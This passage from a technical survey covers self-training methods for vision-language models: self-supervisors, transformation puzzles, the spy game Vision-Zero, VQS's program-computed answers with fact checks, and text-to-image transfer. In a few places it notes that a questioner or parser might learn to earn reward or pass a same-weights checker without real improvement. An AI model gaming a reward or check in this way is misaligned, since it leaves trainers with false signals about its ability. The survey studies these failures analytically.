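| Steps per turn | Supervisor | Skill balancing | After 20 steps | After 40 steps | After 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | No | No | 49.6 | 50.3 | 50.0 |
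| 5 | No | No | 50.4 | 50.4 | 44.9 |
| 20 | Yes | No | 49.8 | 50.8 | 50.8 |
| 5 | Yes | No | 50.6 | 51.7 | 51.7 |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | 51.2 | 51.7 | 52.3 |

Short turns helped early on, but without a supervisor the trained model ended more than three points below the untrained one, plausibly because quicker feedback also lets the questioner learn sooner which bad questions earn reward. Without a supervisor, the share of samples with both a valid question and a correct label fell below 10% late in training. VisPlay's 61% after three rounds is not directly comparable, because it measures only whether the label was correct, and He and colleagues trained the 7B model for fewer steps.

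With the supervisor, short turns scored about 0.8 to 0.9 points higher at every stage. Even shorter turns, of one step each, scored slightly higher after 20 steps (50.9) but did not improve further. Xu and colleagues suggest that the questioner then adapts to temporary weaknesses of a solver that changes after every step. Skill balancing added about half a point by the end, which is a small difference given that each version appears to have been run only once.

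On Qwen3-VL-8B, the full method scored 57.4. Going back to long turns lowered the score by 1.7 points, removing the supervisor by 1.2, and removing skill balancing by 1.0. Training this model without the supervisor did not collapse. About 30% of the samples were still valid and correct at the end, so the stronger model evidently depends less on the supervisor.

### Whether a solver can check its own labels

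The supervisor has the same weights as the solver, so it might approve the solver's mistakes. Xu and colleagues chose this design because it avoids the need for another model, and because a model that can answer a question should also be able to assess the question and the answer. They do not use the questioner as the supervisor because it could earn rewards by approving its own questions.

Throughout the training of Qwen3-VL-8B, the supervisor caught about 90% of the bad samples, and about 70% of the samples it rejected were bad. A stronger model, Qwen3.5-Plus, decided which samples counted as bad. At these rates, if half of 100 samples are bad, the supervisor rejects 45 bad samples and about 19 good ones. About 5 of the remaining 36 are bad, so the share of bad samples falls from 50% to about 14%. Losing good samples matters little because the questioner can write more.

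This is good evidence that the supervisor improves the training set, but it doesn't show whether the supervisor catches the solver's own errors. The test counts a sample as bad if the question is invalid or the label is wrong, and these are very different problems to detect. Suppose 40 of the 50 bad samples have invalid questions and the other 10 have valid questions with wrong labels. A supervisor that caught all 40 but only half of the 10 would still score 90%.

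The supervisor is more likely to catch invalid questions than wrong labels on valid ones, because the wording of an invalid question often shows that a picture can't answer it. If the solver counts a reflection as a second mug, the supervisor works from the same encoder output and will probably accept the answer "2". Still, LLaVA-1.5 did catch some of its own errors when it judged its answers. The filter also keeps mostly questions on which the solver's answers are split, so the model may sometimes have enough evidence to reject a wrong majority answer. It is least likely to reject errors that it makes consistently.

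Qwen3.5-Plus and Qwen3-VL come from the same family, so they may also make some of the same errors, and any shared error would count as a correct label. A more direct test would use only valid questions whose voted labels are wrong, have people supply the right answers, and compare the shared supervisor with one from another family.

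## Answers fixed by transformations, games and programs

A majority vote, a self-judge and RISE's supervisor all score an answer using the model's existing interpretation of the image. A reward is more reliable if something outside the model determines the correct answer in advance. A program can alter an image and record the change, a game can assign a secret role, or a template can calculate an answer from stored facts. The benefit depends on how much of the reward still comes from the model's own output.

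### Puzzles made by altering an image

In the simplest case, the correct answer is the change made to the image. If a program rotates a photograph by 90 degrees and the model has to give the angle, the correct answer is 90 regardless of the model's output. *SSL4RL* (2025) describes the general method, which is to corrupt an image in a known way and reward the model for identifying the corruption.

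*SSL-R1* (Xie, Tonioni and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL on five such puzzles made from 118,000 unlabelled photographs. The model had to name a rotation angle, put nine shuffled patches back in order, match six points between an image and a transformed copy, pick the piece that fills a hole, or pick the crop that comes from the same photograph. Training on any one puzzle raised the 3B model's average over 13 visual benchmarks by 1.5 to 2.1 points. Training on all five raised it from 54.9% to 58.3%.

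These labels are almost never wrong, but they cover little of what an image shows. A model can reorder nine patches of a street scene without reading the shop signs, and the reward never depends on whether a statement about the scene is true.

### Finding the same object twice

VISE, the method that Venkatraman, Thawkar and colleagues (2026), in *Paying More Attention to Visual Tokens in Self-Evolving Large Multimodal Models*, propose, asks about objects and gives up some of that certainty. Each training step uses one unlabelled photograph:

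1. The model names a prominent object in three to eight words, such as "the red car in the center". The prompt tells it to avoid ambiguous objects.
2. It predicts a box around the object.
3. A program flips, crops or slightly rotates and shifts the photograph, and the model predicts a box for the same object again.
4. The program applies the same transformation to the first box and compares the result with the second box.
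5. The program blurs the area inside the first box. The model then answers yes or no to whether the object is clearly visible, once for the original photograph and once for the blurred one.

The two rewards, which count equally, are

$$R_{\text{geo}} = \frac{\text{GIoU}(B_{\text{proj}}, B_{\text{new}}) + 1}{2}, \qquad R_{\text{sem}} = \mathbf{1}[\text{visible before the blur and not after}]$$

$B_{\text{proj}}$ is the first predicted box after the transformation, and $B_{\text{new}}$ is the second prediction. GIoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together, minus the fraction of the smallest enclosing box that neither covers. If a mug lies between 100 and 300 on a horizontal scale of 1,000 and the program flips the photograph, the mug should then lie between 700 and 900. A second box exactly there gets a reward of 1. If the model repeats its original box, the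 boxes don't overlap and half of the enclosing box is empty, so GIoU is −0.5 and the reward is 0.25.

The program has a record of how the photograph changed but not of where the mug was, so $R_{\text{geo}}$ is still 1 if the model draws its box around a bowl both times. The blur should expose this mistake, because the mug stays visible when only the bowl is blurred, but that test relies on the model's own yes-or-no answer. Neither reward penalises a box for being too large. A box around the whole photograph is unchanged by a flip, and blurring everything inside it hides the mug.

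The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-2B. CIDEr measures how closely captions match human-written ones, and CHAIR again measures invented objects.

| Reward | CIDEr on COCO photographs | CHAIR, object level (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 21.5 | 13.2 |
| Random number | 21.4 | not reported |
| Box agreement only | 26.4 | 11.9 |
| Blur test only | 35.5 | 9.1 |
| Both (VISE) | 38.4 | 8.2 |

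The random reward rules out training alone as the cause of the gain. Most of the gain comes from the blur test, the half of the reward that depends on the model's own judgments. The captions mentioned as many real objects as before, so the model did not avoid errors by mentioning fewer objects. Part of the CIDEr gain may come from style, because METEOR, another measure of similarity to human captions, rose only from 26.3 to 27.4. The 8B model had less room to improve on invented objects, and its CHAIR score fell from 11.2 to 10.8.

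### A game with a known spy

*Vision-Zero* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a VLM on the party game "Who is the spy?". Five copies of the model play, four as civilians who receive the same image and one as a spy who receives a blank one. Over two rounds, each player describes its picture in one sentence, and later players can read the earlier clues. The civilians then vote on who the spy is.

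A civilian receives +1 for naming the spy, −1 for naming anyone else and −0.5 for answering "n/a". The program that deals the images determines who the spy is, so these rewards are always correct. They also slightly discourage random guessing. A civilian that rules itself out has four suspects, and a random guess earns $0.25 \times 1 - 0.75 \times 1 = -0.5$ on average, the same as "n/a". Naming a suspect has a higher expected reward than "n/a" only if the clues or the image make that suspect more likely than the others.

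The reward for clues is less secure, because it depends on the votes:

$$r_{\text{spy}} = -0.1\,(v_s - \bar{v}), \qquad r_j = \frac{0.1}{4}(v_s - \bar{v}) - 0.1\,(v_j - \bar{v})$$

Here $v_s$ is the number of votes against the spy, $v_j$ the number against civilian $j$, and $\bar{v}$ the average number against a civilian. If three civilians vote for the spy and one votes for another civilian, the spy gets −0.275, the suspected civilian about −0.006 and the other three about +0.094 each. A civilian can therefore lose its reward by giving a true clue that sounds odd, and the scoring does not penalize a false clue that sounds normal.

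The spy's role is a strange way to teach a model to rely on images. Its prompt tells it to infer the picture's contents from the other clues and state a new feature that is probably correct. The model therefore practices describing a picture it can't see, although the prompt does tell the spy that its image is blank. There is little sign so far that this does harm. When Venkatraman and colleagues tested three versions of Vision-Zero on Qwen3-VL-2B, 41.9% to 45.0% of captions included an invented object, compared with 46.0% before training.

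Training alternates between voting and giving clues. It switches to clues when the civilians find the spy at least 90% of the time and rarely answer "n/a", and back to voting when their error rate reaches 40% or "n/a" makes up half of their answers. Because the spy has the harder job, training also subtracts each role's running average reward from that role's rewards. Without this correction, the model averaged 37.4% on six reasoning benchmarks, below the untrained model's 41.1%.

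Wang and colleagues write in their main text that the spy is given a blank image, but their appendix still describes edited images, and GPT-4o helped make the ones for charts. It is therefore unclear how much outside help went into some of the results.

### From a chart to a reward

The correct vote in Vision-Zero identifies a player and not anything in the picture. VQS, from Heakl and colleagues, supplies answers to ordinary questions about images. Suppose a chart shows that a museum had 40 thousand visitors in 2018 and 65 thousand in 2019. A question about it goes through seven steps:

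1. The model turns the chart into a parse. The prompt asks for every series and data point, with each value copied exactly as printed and also given as a plain number. A constrained decoder blocks any token that would break the schema, the fixed format for charts. The parse now holds 40 for 2018 and 65 for 2019.
2. A hand-written template reads these two fields, subtracts one from the other and produces the question "How much higher is 2019 than 2018?" with the answer 25.
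3. The model rewrites the question to sound natural. The prompt forbids answering it, changing a condition or adding new words, and it does not contain the answer.
4. The fact check turns each field the template read into a short claim. The model, now acting as the checker, judges one claim at a time against the chart. A single "no" removes the question.
5. The same model answers the question four times without the image. The prompt asks for its best guess from the wording alone. If more than half of the guesses are correct, the question goes.
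6. The solver answers eight times with the image. The question stays only if at least one answer is right and at least one is wrong.
7. GRPO trains the solver on the questions that remain.

In symbols, a question with answer $a$ about image $x$ stays if

$$\prod_{c} v(c, x) = 1, \qquad \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4} \mathbf{1}[u_j = a] \le 0.5, \qquad 0 < \hat{p} < 1$$

where $v(c,x)$ is 1 if the checker accepts claim $c$, $u_j$ is a guess made without the image, and $\hat{p}$ is the share of the solver's eight answers that are right. The reward for an answer $y$ is

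$$r(y) = 0.9 \cdot \mathbf{1}[y = a] + 0.1 \cdot \mathbf{1}[y \text{ has the required format}]$$

Suppose three of the eight rollouts correctly answer 25, and the other five add the two values and answer 105. If all eight use the correct format, the right answers earn a reward of 1 and the wrong ones 0.1. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages of about +1.29 and −0.77. A majority vote would have chosen 105 and reversed both signs.

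The other three schemas follow the same plan. The prompt for photographs has the model list the main objects with their attributes and boxes, then relations such as "on" or "holding". The infographic prompt has it list each labelled figure with its value and unit. The diagram prompt has it list labelled parts and arrows, and forbids inventing arrows. The programs also have safeguards. For example, the one that compares the sum of the two highest values with the sum of the three lowest produces no question if there are too few values or the sums are equal.

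### A wrong answer that the fact check caught

Heakl and colleagues trace a chart question that VQS dropped. The chart shows a percentage of GDP by year, and the question asks for the sum of the three highest values. The parse had 4.8 for each of 2021, 2022 and 2023, so the program calculated 14.4. In the fact check, the model read those values as 5.45, 5.4 and 5.45, and VQS dropped the question because these readings disagreed with the parse. The chart shows values between 5.4 and 5.5 for those years, so the parse was wrong.

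In this trace, the model rereads each value and the result is compared with the parse. This check is more demanding than the yes-or-no answer in the method's description. The prompt for this step is not among those published.

The same chart shows that the fact check can find false entries in a parse but not missing ones. The chart's line continues to 2030 and reaches 5.9, but the parse stops at 2023 because the schema allows only 24 points per series. If the model had read all 24 values correctly, every claim would have passed, but the answer would have been 16.3, which is still too low. Similarly, in the photograph of a mug and its reflection, the check can reject a second mug in the parse, but if the parser had overlooked a real mug, there would be no claim to test.

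### What the test without the image removes

The test without the image also removes some of the errors that a language prior causes, even if the checker has accepted them. Suppose that, without the image, the model always guesses that a banana is yellow. VQS then drops the colour question for every yellow banana and keeps it for green ones, where the solver needs the image. If the parser wrongly records a green banana as yellow, the computed answer matches the guesses, so VQS drops that question too.

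This protection covers only questions whose answer is the prior's guess. If a wrong colour label changes a count of yellow objects, blind guesses will rarely match the resulting number, so the test will usually keep the question. The test also removes some good yes-or-no questions, since at least three of four random guesses will match the answer about 31% of the time. Like any filter based on guesses, it probably misses some questions whose wording gives away the answer, as the results of Asadi and colleagues suggest.

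### Training the parser without labels

Before VQS builds any questions, it trains the parser on its own best work. The parser writes four parses of each image, and the checker judges every claim in them. If parse $z$ makes $n$ claims about image $x$, its score is the share that pass:

$$P(z) = \frac{v(c_1, x) + \dots + v(c_n, x)}{n}$$

The best parse becomes a training example if it scores at least 0.10 above the average of the four and contains at least four claims. In one illustration, all eight claims in one parse pass, but only six pass in another, which gets a mug's color wrong by calling it blue and puts it on the wrong side of a book. The four parses average 0.75, so the method keeps the best one. If all four had scored 0.95, it would have kept none, because the parser would have had little to learn from them. This rule produced 4,792 examples from 12,000 images.

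Heakl and colleagues compared it with simpler ways of choosing the example. They checked 150 samples by hand to measure parse precision (the percentage of claims that are correct) and answer accuracy. The solver's accuracy is the 2B model's average over ten benchmarks, which was 59.2% before training.

| Parser's training example | Parse precision | Answer accuracy | Solver accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
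| None (untrained parser) | 80.8 | 86.8 | 58.0 |
| One of the four at random | 82.1 | 91.0 | 61.5 |
| One that the checker accepts as a whole | 85.0 | 94.0 | 62.0 |
| The one with most claims verified | 87.6 | 96.1 | 62.4 |

Checking claim by claim gave the best parser. A single verdict on a whole parse is the same for one error as for five, so several parses often tie and one is picked at random. For the solver, however, most of the benefit came from training the parser at all. Training it on a random parse, with no checking, accounted for 3.5 of the 4.4 points between the first row and the last.

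That is hard to reconcile with the researchers' explanation for the first row. They suggest that the untrained parser left the solver below its starting point because 13.2% of the answers were wrong. But from the first row to the second, wrong answers fall by 4.2 points and the solver gains 3.5 points. From the second row to the last, wrong answers fall by another 5.1 points and the solver gains only 0.9. Something else about the untrained parser's questions probably hurts the solver too, perhaps how varied they are or which ones pass the filters. With 150 samples, a four-point difference in answer accuracy could also be due to chance.

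A parser trained on a checker's verdicts might learn to pass the checks without becoming more accurate. To test for this, the researchers compared its parses with human annotations using F1, which penalizes both missing and false entries. F1 rose by 5.0 points on photographs, 6.6 on charts and 7.4 on diagrams, so the parser did become more accurate when measured against human annotations, even though its training score ignores omissions.

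### How often the answers are right

Human raters judged answers to 500 generated questions, 125 for each type of image. Majority voting chose the most frequent of five solver answers and kept it if at least two of the five matched (a share above 0.3). The self-judge chose from the same five answers.

| Source of the answer | Correct, among those kept | Questions kept | Wrong answers kept (approximate) |
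|---|---|---|---|
| VQS | 94.4% | 76.0% | 21 |
| Self-judge | 82.2% | 90.8% | 81 |
| Majority vote | 76.4% | 92.0% | 109 |

VQS let through about a fifth as many wrong answers as the vote. It also kept the smallest share of the questions, which raises accuracy by itself. VQS kept about 359 correct answers and the self-judge about 373, so the advantage of VQS was that it kept far fewer wrong ones. A fairer test would have raised the vote's threshold until it kept 76% of the questions, as VQS did.

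The self-judge also had a weak prompt, which asked for a one-word yes or no without giving criteria or requesting reasons. Wang and colleagues showed in their work on SIMA how much criteria can help a judge. Even so, a 12-point gap is large, and wrong labels matter more than discarded questions when the model can write as many questions as it needs.

The rewriting step introduced few errors. In a check of 437 questions, the final wording still matched the program in at least 99.1% of cases for all three model sizes. All four errors with the 8B model swapped the two years in a yes-or-no comparison, which made the stored answer wrong.

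### What each part of VQS contributes

The next table removes one part of VQS at a time, again with the 2B model.

| Version | Solver accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full VQS | 62.4 |
| No difficulty filter | 62.1 |
| No constrained decoding | 61.9 |
| No test without the image | 61.8 |
| No fact check | 60.9 |
| Before training | 59.2 |
| Untrained parser | 58.0 |

The order of the last two rows matters most. Training on answers that a program calculates perfectly from a poor parse can make the solver perform worse than no training. The fact check accounts for 1.5 of the 3.2 points gained, and each of the other filters accounts for 0.6 or less.

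Within each template family, VQS orders questions from the fewest operations to the most. Shuffling them lowered the score to 61.3, an effect about as large as that of the smaller filters combined. Training on families of medium difficulty worked better than training on easy or hard ones, which gave scores of 60.8 and 61.1.

The solver improved most on questions that combine several facts. Its accuracy rose by 7.4 points on questions about differences between chart values and by 5.8 points on questions about connections in diagrams, but it barely changed on questions about whether an object is present or what colour it is. VQS therefore seems to improve how the model uses what it reads in an image more than how well it sees, although the model may have had little left to learn from clean labels for simple questions.

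### Whether the checker is independent

The parser and the checker have the same weights, so the checker might accept the parser's mistakes. To test this, Heakl and colleagues took 1,170 claims from the parser and added 247 false ones, made by changing a number or a label. The checker rejected 244 of the 247, so it doesn't accept everything.

This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the planted errors are random changes that the parser was not especially likely to make. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that a checker can be very good at catching random errors and still miss the ones its generator tends to make, so a test has to use the generator's own errors.

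The VQS figures allow a rough version of that test. The trained parser's precision was 87.6%, so about 12.4% of its claims were wrong, but the checker rejected only 5.6% of the parser's claims. Even if every rejection was justified, the checker accepted at least $(12.4 - 5.6)/12.4$, or about 55%, of the parser's real errors, compared with 1.2% of the planted ones. If the untrained parser wrote the audited claims, the figure is about 71%. The precision and rejection figures come from separate evaluations, so the estimate is approximate, but the difference between real and planted errors is too large to ignore. Many of the accepted errors evidently don't affect an answer, since a template reads only a few fields and a comparison can still be correct when a value is slightly wrong.

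*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from medical images. Six VLMs checked proposed answers and, on average, accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones. Every model was more likely to accept its own errors than those of the others, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high after adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were. Medical questions are harder to check than ordinary ones, so the rates may not carry over to questions about mugs and bar charts, but VQS runs the same risk of a model favoring its own errors.

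Jin and colleagues also offer some evidence that asking a checker about small claims helps, though it doesn't make the checker independent. When a model solved the problem again without seeing the wrong answer, it repeated the same error or a compatible one 79.0% of the time. It did better when it had to examine one visual detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from an alternative. This caught 23.9% of the wrongly accepted answers but also overturned 12.1% of the rightly accepted ones.

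To find where the VQS checker is weakest, Heakl and colleagues gave the same claims to four other models. Among the claims that the checker had accepted, at least two of these models rejected 26.7% of those about diagram arrows, 8.3% of those about chart values and none of those about an object's existence. These percentages are not error rates, because the four models can also be wrong and all five may make the same mistakes. Still, arrows are a clear weak point, and questions about them produced the second-largest gain of any family.

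The researchers conclude that an independent check needs a larger model, not just one from another family, because two 8B checkers from different families agreed with each other more than the 2B checker agreed with its larger relative. But accurate checkers agree mainly because both are right, so overall agreement is a poor measure of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often models give the same answer when both are wrong. This happened more often between accurate models, and between models that share a developer or base architecture. A larger checker would probably catch more errors, but it is doubtful that a larger Qwen model can check a smaller one independently.

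### What templates and schemas leave out

VQS uses human-written programs instead of human answers. Its 70 template families were written once, and the programs work on any number of images, so each question takes very little human effort. But the gain depends on the number of families. It was 1.9 points with ten and 3.2 with all 70, where it was still rising, so further gains would take more hand-written templates.

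To avoid this work, Heakl and colleagues tried having the model write the programs, using the same parses. They prompted it for a question, a short answer and a Python function that computes the answer from the parse, and forbade writing the answer into the code. The solver reached 61.4%, a point below its result with the fixed templates. Raters found that only 85.3% of the questions matched what their programs computed. A program can run without error and return the expected answer even when the question means something else, and the fact check doesn't test for this mismatch.

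The schemas set a harder limit, because a photograph's parse has room for only ten objects, three attributes per object and twelve relations. If a photograph shows 14 mugs, the parse can list at most ten, so the computed count will be wrong even if all ten pass the fact check. Templates also can't be used to generate questions about why a person looks worried or what is about to happen, because the parse has no field for either. Votes and self-judges are less accurate, but they can handle any question with a short answer, and a judge can also score longer answers.

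Generating the picture from the program removes the risk of parsing it incorrectly. In *Trace* (2026), one internal state determines the image, the question and the answer, across 1,000 tasks in 11 visual domains. Training on these tasks raised average benchmark scores by 3.5 points for a 3B model and 4.1 for a 7B model. The labels are as reliable as the code, but the approach needs a program that can draw each kind of scene, and it can't use the unlabelled photographs that made self-generated signals attractive.

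## What carries over between text, images and image generation

Training on text avoids mislabelled photographs, as does drawing scenes with a program, and text problems with checkable answers are much easier to collect. Whether text training helps a VLM depends on what carries over to images, and researchers use "transfer" to mean four different things.

| What carries over | Example | Evidence that would show it |
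|---|---|---|
| The training recipe | Rewarding majority votes, first on text problems and then on diagrams | The same procedure, rerun on the new material, beats the starting model and a control such as random rewards |
| The judge or reward model | A judge trained on text ranks answers about photographs | It agrees with known labels on the new material, and models trained on its scores improve |
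| The skill | A model trained only on text solves more problems with diagrams | Scores rise on material that was absent from training, and the answers still depend on the image |
| Performance on new kinds of image | A model trained on photographs improves on charts | Scores rise on types of image that were absent from training |

The recipe has the most direct evidence of carrying over from text to images, since majority voting and the text self-rewarding loop both brought some gains when researchers reran them on images. Transfer to new kinds of image is less certain, given the results of Lin and colleagues' judge on NoCaps and MM-Zero on ChartQA.

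Skills are the hardest to test, because a model can answer many questions about images from the text alone. Text-only training could raise a score on an image benchmark just by making the model better at guessing. Running the benchmark without the images, before and after training, would show how much of the gain comes from guessing.

### Perceiving facts and combining them

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning*, studied models that take audio and video as well as images and text. Nine models answered about 4,000 multiple-choice questions on real videos, each about a single fact, and got 94.7% right on average. The researchers then took the questions that all nine had answered correctly and combined their facts into new questions. Accuracy fell to 64.1% with two facts per question and 62.3% with three. These models evidently struggle to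 combine facts even when they can perceive each one, though some of the errors may come from looking at the wrong moment in the video, since the combined questions don't say which facts matter.

To find out whether a model can improve at one of these abilities without the other, Cheng and colleagues compared gradients. Let $g_E$ be the gradient of the loss on single-fact questions and $g_R$ the gradient on combined questions. Subtracting the part of $g_R$ that points along $g_E$ leaves

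$$r = g_R - \frac{g_E^{\top} g_R}{\lVert g_E \rVert^2}\, g_E$$

A small step against $r$ improves reasoning while leaving the perception loss on the training questions almost unchanged. On held-out questions, this step lowered Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's reasoning loss by 6.0% and its perception loss by 0.06%, compared with 7.4% and 2.1% for an ordinary step of the same length. The two gradients overlap, with a cosine of about 0.54, but most of the improvement in reasoning did not depend on the overlap. This makes it plausible that text could train the reasoning part alone. However, the measurement covers one small step from one model's starting weights, and a full training run could behave differently.

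### Training on text, testing on video

In the main experiment, the researchers first trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to imitate worked solutions, then trained it with GRPO on multiple-choice questions with gold answers. They kept the audio and image encoders frozen. The training was "text-only" in a limited sense, because the best training text consisted of scripts describing the sights and sounds in real videos. For comparison, the researchers trained the same model on videos, with the same GRPO questions but different solutions for the imitation stage.

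| Training | Reasoning, average of nine scores | Perception, average of five scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.80 | 77.37 |
| Text: imitation only | 39.92 | 73.35 |
| Text: imitation, then GRPO | 49.39 | 76.41 |
| Video: imitation, then GRPO | 47.37 | 79.07 |
| Text: imitation, then GRPO, then a short GRPO run on video | 48.48 | 78.50 |

Text-only training produced the better reasoning score and took 284 GPU-hours, against 655. More than half of its two-point lead comes from a single task, in which the model has to reply naturally in a social scene and another language model grades the reply. On the other eight scores, the lead averages one point. Text-only training also improved Qwen2.5-Omni-3B and two small Gemma 4 models by 3.2 to 7.7 points on average.

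Perception got slightly worse. Nearly all of the loss came from imitating text, and GRPO then recovered most of it. A short run on video, using about a tenth of the input tokens of the full video GRPO run, raised perception above its starting level but lowered the reasoning score by 0.9 points.

The choice of text mattered a great deal. After the model had learned to imitate general reasoning text, GRPO on general and mathematical questions raised the reasoning average to 44.64, while GRPO on the video scripts raised it to 48.91. About half of the gain therefore seems to come from practising any kind of reasoning, and the rest from training on text that resembles the test.

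Cheng and colleagues also tried scripts about fictional events. Qwen3.7-Max, a separate language model, wrote the scripts, questions, answers and explanations, and training on them still raised the average to 47.50. As with pictures drawn by a program, the script determines the answer, so labeling doesn't depend on interpreting a real video correctly. A VLM could in principle write such scripts for itself, but this experiment is distillation because an outside model wrote them.

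A further experiment used OmniGAIA, a set of tasks in which a model has to use tools over several turns and combine evidence from different media. Training Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on text-only records of tool use raised its success rate from 3.6% to 13.1%. OmniAtlas, which another team trained on multimodal data, reached 13.3%. The text-trained model did worse than OmniAtlas on easy tasks (14.8% against 22.1%) but better on medium ones (15.0% against 11.3%) and hard ones (6.4% against 3.9%). The two teams used different data and training methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of leaving out images and sound.

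### How much of the gain needs a teacher

Bousselham, Kuehne and Schmid (2025), in *VOLD*, tested text-only training on still images. Their student was Qwen2.5-VL-3B and their teacher was Qwen3-8B, which cannot process images. The student first imitates the teacher's written reasoning on mathematics, programming and science problems. It then trains with GRPO on text-only mathematics problems with gold answers, and for each token of its rollouts the teacher supplies the probabilities it would have given to the next token. One version of the loss is

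$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[(1 - r)\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid h_t) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t)\big)\Big]$$

where $h_t$ is the question plus everything the student has written so far, and $r$ is 1 for a correct rollout and 0 for a wrong one. The factor $1 - r$ switches the teacher off when the student has found a correct solution of its own. On wrong rollouts, the added term pulls the student's predictions toward the teacher's.

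Each average in the next table is the unweighted mean of the paper's scores on eight image benchmarks. MathVision and LogicVista test mathematics and logic with images, and MMStar is more general.

| Text-only training | Average | MathVision | LogicVista | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.9 | 21.9 | 40.3 | 55.9 |
| GRPO only | 38.8 | 23.8 | 40.1 | 55.2 |
| Imitation of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, then GRPO | 40.8 | 24.4 | 41.1 | 55.2 |
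| VOLD | 42.8 | 28.0 | 45.0 | 55.2 |

GRPO without a teacher comes closest to self-training, and it produced only 0.9 of the 4.9 points that VOLD gained. The run lasted only 60 steps, so a longer one might have gained more. Two models that started from the same weights and trained on images averaged 39.4 and 39.9, both below VOLD. Neither had a teacher guiding each token, so the comparison doesn't show that text is better training material than images.

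The teacher's guidance helped only when the student already wrote like the teacher. When the student had imitated DeepSeek-R1, adding guidance from Qwen3-8B left the average at 40.8. A copy of the student used as the teacher would easily meet this condition, but the student would learn little from it.

The MMStar score never rose above its starting value. Imitating Qwen3-8B's reasoning lowered it to 49.7, and only GRPO combined with guidance brought it back to 55.2. As in the video experiments, imitating text harmed performance on images until later training repaired it.

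*Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar split in a small side experiment. The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B on 260,000 text examples, mostly Korean questions, with reasoning written by Qwen3-32B. The model improved on two Korean image benchmarks that require reasoning, one on science and one on common sense. It improved little or not at all on K-Viscuit, which tests facts about Korean culture with multiple-choice questions. This makes sense, since a worked mathematics solution can't teach a model what a particular dish looks like. But the experiment covers only one model, and earlier studies the paper cites reported gains on a wide range of image benchmarks, so the split may not be general.

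### What a direct test would need

None of these text-only experiments used self-generated labels. Cheng et al. and Bousselham et al. rewarded matches with reference answers, and Son et al. trained their model to imitate a larger one. The results show that some reasoning skill transfers from text to images, which is necessary for text-only self-training to help a VLM. The experiments didn't test whether a model's own labels would be good enough to teach that skill.

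A direct test of transfer from text to images would train the language part of a VLM with a text-only method such as R-Zero, then evaluate the model on images. A second run with gold answers on the same text would show how much worse the results are with self-made labels, and an evaluation without the images would show whether any gain comes from better guessing. Training on voted answers rarely does better than training on gold answers to the same problems, so a run as short as VOLD's would probably gain no more than the 0.9 points from GRPO alone.

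One advantage of text self-play over self-play on images is that the model has no picture to misperceive, so it cannot label a green banana yellow. But it also gets no practice in perceiving images, and the perception losses after imitation suggest that some training on images would still be necessary.

### Judges trained on text

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BaseReward*, tested whether the ability to judge answers carries over between text and images. They used reward models, which output a score instead of writing a verdict. To build them, they replaced the output layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a small network that produces one number for each answer. The loss has the same form as in DPO, with this number in place of $\beta\,\Delta(y)$. They trained a separate reward model on each of 11 preference datasets, five with images and six with text only. The table shows six of the 11 models.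 The hallucination column comes from VL-RewardBench, the next two come from Multimodal RewardBench, and the last is an average over two text-only benchmarks.

| Training pairs | Hallucination | Visual question answering | Safety | Text-only judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V (images) | 92.4 | 79.5 | 81.7 | 67.1 |
| MMPR (images) | 95.5 | 84.0 | 97.7 | 64.7 |
| R1-Reward (images) | 78.4 | 84.1 | 38.2 | 71.2 |
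| Tulu-3 (text) | 60.4 | 83.0 | 94.7 | 71.2 |
| Olmo-2 (text) | 57.6 | 85.6 | 85.4 | 75.2 |
| Ultra-Hard (text) | 62.6 | 85.8 | 60.2 | 76.9 |

The reward model trained on Ultra-Hard's 63,000 text pairs averaged 71.5 across three multimodal benchmarks, compared with 64.0 for the one trained on MMPR's two million image pairs and 74.0 for the best image-trained model. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of this performance to the safety and mathematics content of the text data. Text pairs might therefore help Lin and colleagues' self-trained judge, which scored only 33% on the same safety category.

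The average hides a large gap on hallucination, the result that matters most for images. The text-trained reward models scored about 58 to 63% there, while the image-trained ones scored 78 to 96%. Models seem to learn from text pairs what makes an answer correct, safe or well reasoned in general, but not how to spot an invented object in an image description. Part of the gap may come from familiarity, since VL-RewardBench took its hallucination pairs from existing preference collections, and some training pairs may be similar.

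The strong results on visual question answering are harder to interpret. The underlying VLM could already process images before this training, so its reward model may be checking short answers against the picture, or it may be choosing the answer that sounds more likely. Scoring the same pairs with the images removed would help distinguish these explanations.

In the other direction, adding image pairs to a set of text pairs brought no improvement on the two text-only benchmarks, and language models of similar size without vision did better than the VLM after training on the same text. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend separate reward models for text and multimodal prompts. All of their preference labels came from existing datasets, so the study is only indirect evidence about self-rewarding. It does suggest that training a VLM to grade text would improve its grading of relevance or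 safety much more than its ability to check facts in a picture.

### What visual training does to text skills

Li and colleagues also tested their Vision-SR1 models on text-only benchmarks. After training on questions about images, the models did worse than before on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on MATH-500. Their scores fell less than those of models trained with the answer reward alone, and they improved on tests of general knowledge. Visual training can therefore weaken some text skills, just as text training can somewhat weaken perception.

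Vision-SR1's visual reward mostly gives the model practice in reasoning from text, so the smaller losses are not evidence of better vision. A control trained for the same computing time on ordinary text problems would show whether the descriptions matter. Because the method uses gold answers, these results also don't show how training on self-generated labels affects text skills.

### From answering questions to drawing

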